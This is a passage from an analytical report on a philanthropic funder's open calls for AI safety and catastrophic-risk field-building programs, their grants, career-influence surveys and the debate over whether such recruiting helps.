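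The newcomers may run the same experiments that existing researchers would have run, so the distinction depends on whether the grant's main purpose is to produce findings or to produce researchers. That is hard to judge in a university, where doctoral students learn research mostly by doing it and a lab's ordinary budget therefore also trains people. Rose and Bergal let applicants apply when in doubt. They preferred that applicants use another team's call if it suited the project better, and they might forward a misdirected application. They mentioned the funder's AI governance call, since closed, as the most likely overlap.

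### The companion call for programs and events

The other 2024 call covered more subjects but fewer kinds of project. Rose and Bergal asked for proposals for fellowships, internships, courses, conferences, retreats and similar activities on effective altruism, global catastrophic risks, biosecurity, forecasting and the use of AI to improve people's reasoning. The activities could teach skills, offer mentorship, open up jobs or help people meet, and could be for people at any career stage.

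Examples of funded projects included Condor Camp, a summer program for Brazilian students interested in work on existential risks; the Research Scholars Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which supported people starting research on catastrophic risks; and Effective Altruism Global, a series of conferences for the wider movement. The team had also paid for a workshop on using AI to improve "epistemics", or how people form and test beliefs. Its organizers were academics from New York University, the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Objectives Institute and Metaculus, which runs a forecasting website.

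An AI safety retreat would fit both calls. The team preferred that such projects apply under the AI call, but told applicants that the choice was unlikely to affect the outcome. The same team handled both calls, so having two mostly helped applicants see what the team was looking for.

Some projects that would have suited the 2021 outreach call, such as a podcast about engineered pandemics, fit neither the AI call nor the call for programs and events. The team no longer publicly asked for such projects, but it directed applicants to its general application, through which they could still get funding.

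### What had changed since 2021

| | Outreach call, 2021 | AI call, 2024 | Programs-and-events call, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The long-term future | Transformative AI | Effective altruism, catastrophic risks and related topics |
| Intended participants | Mainly people aged 15 to 25, for programs | No age range; includes mid-career professionals | Any career stage |
| First step | Short pre-proposal | Application form | Application form |
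| Expected timing | Reply within two months | Most decisions within eight weeks, later three months | Most decisions within eight weeks, later three months |

The biggest change was the greater focus on AI safety, which was one of several causes an outreach project might cover in 2021 and had its own call in 2024. Bergal wrote in March 2026 that the team was by then mostly focused on AI. The wider age range was a smaller change, because Rose had already dropped the upper limit in 2022 and accepted the idea of projects for mid-career professionals.

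Rose and Bergal did not mention pre-proposals or planning grants in either of the new calls. Someone with a half-formed idea could still apply, since the team welcomed small requests and advised people to apply when unsure, but the team no longer advertised three months of funding to test whether an idea was good.

The estimated wait for a decision has grown. In 2024 Rose and Bergal expected to decide most applications within eight weeks if applicants answered questions promptly. By early 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* listed three months, as the AI call now does. This may still be no slower than the 2021 process, because applicants then were promised only a reply within two months, and that reply could be an invitation to send more information.

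Coefficient Giving does not explain the change in either call. A staff shortage is a plausible reason, since its AI teams said in the hiring notice *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they had limited capacity to investigate grants. Applicants in a hurry can ask for a faster decision, but the team does not promise one.

### Recent grants for this kind of work

In 2025 the team funded projects that match the AI call. In January it gave £845,790 (about $1.04 million) to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches people the machine-learning engineering they need for technical jobs in AI alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*.

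FAR.AI, which hosted the New Orleans workshop, received much more. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records $6.65 million over two years for FAR.Futures, a set of events, outreach and other programs meant to build and coordinate the fields of AI safety research and governance. That is more than the outreach call gave out in its first thirteen months. It is also a big change from when Rose and Bergal wrote that the team had funded few events of this type.

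The descriptions of the ARENA and FAR.AI grants don't mention an open call, so it is unclear whether the money came through one. Descriptions of the course grants, by contrast, usually say that Open Philanthropy "sought applications for this funding". ARENA and FAR.AI had also received grants before the AI call opened, in July 2024 and April 2024 respectively. Even if they applied through the call for their later grants, the team already knew them, so they are poor evidence that it brought in applicants the team didn't know, which was a main reason for having open calls.

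A smaller grant is closer to what Rose and Bergal said was neglected. In June 2025 Conjecture, an AI company, received about $223,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp, according to Longterm Wiki. Conjecture had also been funded before, receiving a similar amount for an AI safety training program in May 2023.

### Whether the calls are still open

In August 2026 the AI call was open "until further notice", and Coefficient Giving was assessing applications as they came in. The funder's own page showed the call for programs and events as open in February 2026. Depression Center's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism* still listed that call in June, though outside listings can stay up after a call has closed. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving also had *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

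## Evidence that the funding worked, and the objections

### The multiplier argument

The team's case for funding recruitment rests on what Asya Bergal calls the multiplier effect. Suppose you can spend a little time either doing direct work or getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend is probably better, because your efforts then lead to almost two careers' worth of work instead of one.

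Bergal notes that this depends on how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are, and on how good your own direct work would have been. It also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of direct work by either of you is worth one unit and the friend would work for 30 years. A year of recruiting means giving up one unit of your own work, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the friend joins by more than one in 30, or about 3%. If transformative AI arrives so soon that only five years of the friend's work matter, the threshold rises to 20%. If the friend would have joined anyway and only starts six months earlier because of you, you lose a year of your direct work and gain half a year of theirs.

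People Bergal asked about their careers described both large and small effects. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had saved her perhaps six months, though those contacts also led to a summer fellowship.

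### Two surveys of people in the field

Bergal's main evidence that it is possible to influence careers reliably, despite the role of chance, comes from two surveys that the team ran in 2020 and 2023.

In 2020 the team invited 242 people to take a survey, and 217 answered. The team or its advisers expected most of those invited to have especially valuable careers in longtermist work. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them. Bergal and Zabel chose the 2021 call's age range partly because of these answers. They added that about a quarter of respondents had heard of the ideas by 18, although few projects were aimed at people that young.

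The preferred age is weaker evidence than it looks. The respondents had all taken to these ideas, so naturally many wished they had found them sooner. Someone who heard about them at 16 and found them off-putting would probably not have been invited to respond.

Respondents credited university groups with 65 to 75% of the impact from all effective altruism groups. But groups and discussion platforms together got only 10 to 20% of the impact credited to the 34 influences the team asked about, so university groups had at most about 15% of the total. Organizations got 60 to 70%, and books, blogs and other content got 20 to 30%. When respondents instead listed the few things that had helped them most, groups came up more often than any other influence on the team's list.

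The team had thought it plausible that a few efforts had over 100 times as much impact as the rest. Rose found a much flatter distribution, though the differences were still large. This is mildly encouraging for a program that funds many kinds of projects. But the team already thought the 34 influences were worth asking about, so a new project from an open call could easily do much worse than any of them.

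The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations as well as people early in their careers. They listed their four most important influences without being given options, so they could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The table gives some of the answers.

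| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of the 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and its regional conferences | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| European Summer Program on Rationality | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves. If such an organization supplies names of people it has helped, its share will be too high. People answering a survey from their field's largest funder may also have had that funder's programs in mind. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

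Both surveys also leave out most of the people for whom recruitment failed. Rose says the 2020 data mainly covers success stories and includes little about people who left or who might have joined in other circumstances. Even these respondents reported bad experiences more often with organizations and writing linked to the rationality community than with others. The personal stories in Bergal's post have the same limitation. Bergal picked nine people who seemed to be doing valuable work, two of them colleagues at Coefficient Giving, and admits to some cherry-picking.

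It can also be hard to tell which way the influence ran. Rose (2021) points out in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that a fair number of respondents had founded or organized the groups they credited. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, as some of them said, but people who start such a group are usually interested already. A selective program could get better evidence by following the applicants it narrowly rejected and comparing them with those it narrowly accepted.

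So many survey respondents named these programs unprompted that the programs probably had some effect. But the surveys don't measure how many people would have entered the field anyway, or what each additional person cost.

The results are also old. Most of the effects reported in the first survey happened between 2015 and 2018, and most of those in the second between 2020 and 2022. Bergal advises against assuming that the same programs work as well now. Before 2023 many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, but newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

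### What became of projects funded through the calls

The surveys provide even less evidence about the open calls. The outreach call opened in July 2021, so its grantees had little time to affect answers that mostly concern 2020 to 2022. None of the four projects Rose described in 2022 is among the common influences Bergal lists, but given the timing, this is only weak evidence against them. The most frequently named programs were well established before the call opened, so they can't be counted as its successes.

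*Asterisk* is still running. According to the magazine, Clara Collier remains its editor in chief and shops across the United States sell the print edition. Manifund's *Asterisk Magazine* records $70,000 in outside donations for an AI blogging fellowship, compared with $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy. The later grants to *Asterisk* and the Eon Essay Contest suggest that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but they don't show whether any readers or entrants went on to work on catastrophic risks.

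The Apollo Fellowship may have helped the career of Aric Floyd, who hosts the video series *AI in Context*. Floyd told Bergal about teaching at a youth program called the Atlas Fellowship and later at "the Apollo program in the UK", which is probably the Apollo Fellowship. Chana Messinger, a colleague from that teaching work, later brought him into video production at 80,000 Hours. Atlas may deserve more of the credit than Apollo.

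### Objections to recruiting

In an appendix, Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm. It can produce careless content, which the 2021 call had warned about, and it can give influence to people who make the field worse. Bergal mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruism donor who was convicted of fraud. Bergal still guesses that the work of groups focused on catastrophic risks has been very positive overall. The post gives little argument for that guess, and Bergal invites readers who disagree to talk about it in person.

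Bergal's optimism applies to projects run by "thoughtful, high-context individuals", meaning people who know the field well. An open call also attracts people who don't, so the case for open calls depends more on good screening than Bergal's general case for capacity building does.

Bergal and Zabel had feared that programs might harm young people. The surveys can't show how often this happened, because a teenager who had a bad time and left would rarely be in the sample. The expected benefit of recruiting teenagers may have fallen. When a reader of Bergal's post on LessWrong asked about short timelines to advanced AI, one commenter conceded that such timelines weaken the case for work with high-school students. The commenter argued that the case still holds for most other people, because many start doing useful work within a year. Another commenter had seen some high-school students do so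 too.

Another reader guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never become as good as AI systems at AI research. This is a serious problem for programs that train researchers. It matters less for policy and communication, and one commenter argued that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation.

Recruitment has also been narrow. Rose found that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44% of the impact from all groups, or 53% after giving more weight to respondents whose careers the team expected to be more valuable. Advisers chose respondents from among people they knew, which favors places where the community was already strong, and the four groups were older than many others. Even so, these universities may be the best places to recruit. Rose saw room for more impact at universities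 such as Princeton and MIT, but expanding there would do little to address Adam Steinberg's complaint about a focus on elite students.

One LessWrong commenter had met dozens of people with experience in other worthwhile fields who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Someone familiar with Kairos, which supports AI safety student groups, replied that the field needs managers, recruiters and policy staff as well as researchers. Kairos had also tried to word its decision emails so that people better suited to other work would consider that work. The same person called the situation an emergency for which many people should drop what they are doing, and readers who doubt that have less reason to accept the rest of the reply.

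Perhaps the most damaging possibility is that recruiting speeds up the development of dangerous AI. A commenter argued that earlier capacity building led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if their founding is counted, the overall effect has probably been strongly negative. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts costs that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of concern about the risks, but still found the negative verdict "pretty plausible". Habryka thought some capacity building was predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending largely on whether it sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI.

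Figures on former MATS participants are more reassuring. One commenter cited an analysis in which 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities, or more than 50 people in safety for each one in capabilities. Another commenter, who referred to "our alumni", gave a much lower ratio of eight to one, based on following careers over time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much each group matters. The same commenter guessed that one new safety researcher could make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, since far fewer people work on safety. However, some alignment research may itself help companies build stronger systems, which a count of job titles doesn't show.

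Finally, people who recruit have less time for direct work. Bergal thinks many of the people whom organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to lead capacity-building organizations. Bergal has no rigorous method for this comparison and relies on intuition, supported by comments from four people who don't work on capacity building. Two work at Coefficient Giving and two at Redwood, for which Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million.

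Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, was unsure how many of those hires had the necessary ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, wanted people doing direct work to spend more of their time helping with capacity building. Greenblatt's suggestion looks safer. A researcher who mentors newcomers for a few weeks gives up little research, and the newcomers learn from someone who does the work. If too many talented people become full-time recruiters, fewer are left to do the direct work that recruiting is meant to expand.

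### Open calls or a search for founders

Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call for proposals on January 25, 2026, to free staff to find and fill gaps themselves, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It still expected its total giving on AI governance to grow that year. The call had generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims, so it was poorly suited to filling gaps that needed such an organization.

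By contrast, the Effective Giving & Careers team received 474 applications to its first open call, held earlier in 2026 for organizations that help people into high-impact careers. The team had put the chance of receiving more than 40 at 25%, according to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). It had expected to spend about $5 million but awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organizations, and other Coefficient Giving funds expected to support up to 16 more.

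Many of the strongest applicants came from well outside the effective altruism network, and the team had not previously known about several of them. This is better evidence for open calls than anything from the outreach program, because it shows that experienced grantmakers had misjudged both the size and the quality of their field. The result may not carry over to AI safety, because the careers call covered many causes, above all global health, where far more organizations already exist. The team also had to sort through 474 applications to find its 28 grantees, and the AI governance staff wanted to do less of this kind of work.

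Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders, in September 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, the funder is taking ideas from anyone, recruiting talent scouts, offering a bounty for successful referrals and approaching possible founders directly. It is looking mainly for new direct work on AI risk, so Tailwind does not replace the capacity-building calls.

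The grants are much larger than those from the outreach call. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organization, and $20 million to more than $200 million for the largest projects. The smallest amount is about what the average successful applicant to the outreach call received in its first year. The money for developing an idea serves the same purpose as the old three-month planning grants.

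Coefficient Giving can now move very quickly when it is convinced. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and few strangers have credentials that strong. The scouts and referral bounties will help people whom somebody in the network knows or notices. Everyone else has to rely on the public form, and Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer every submission.
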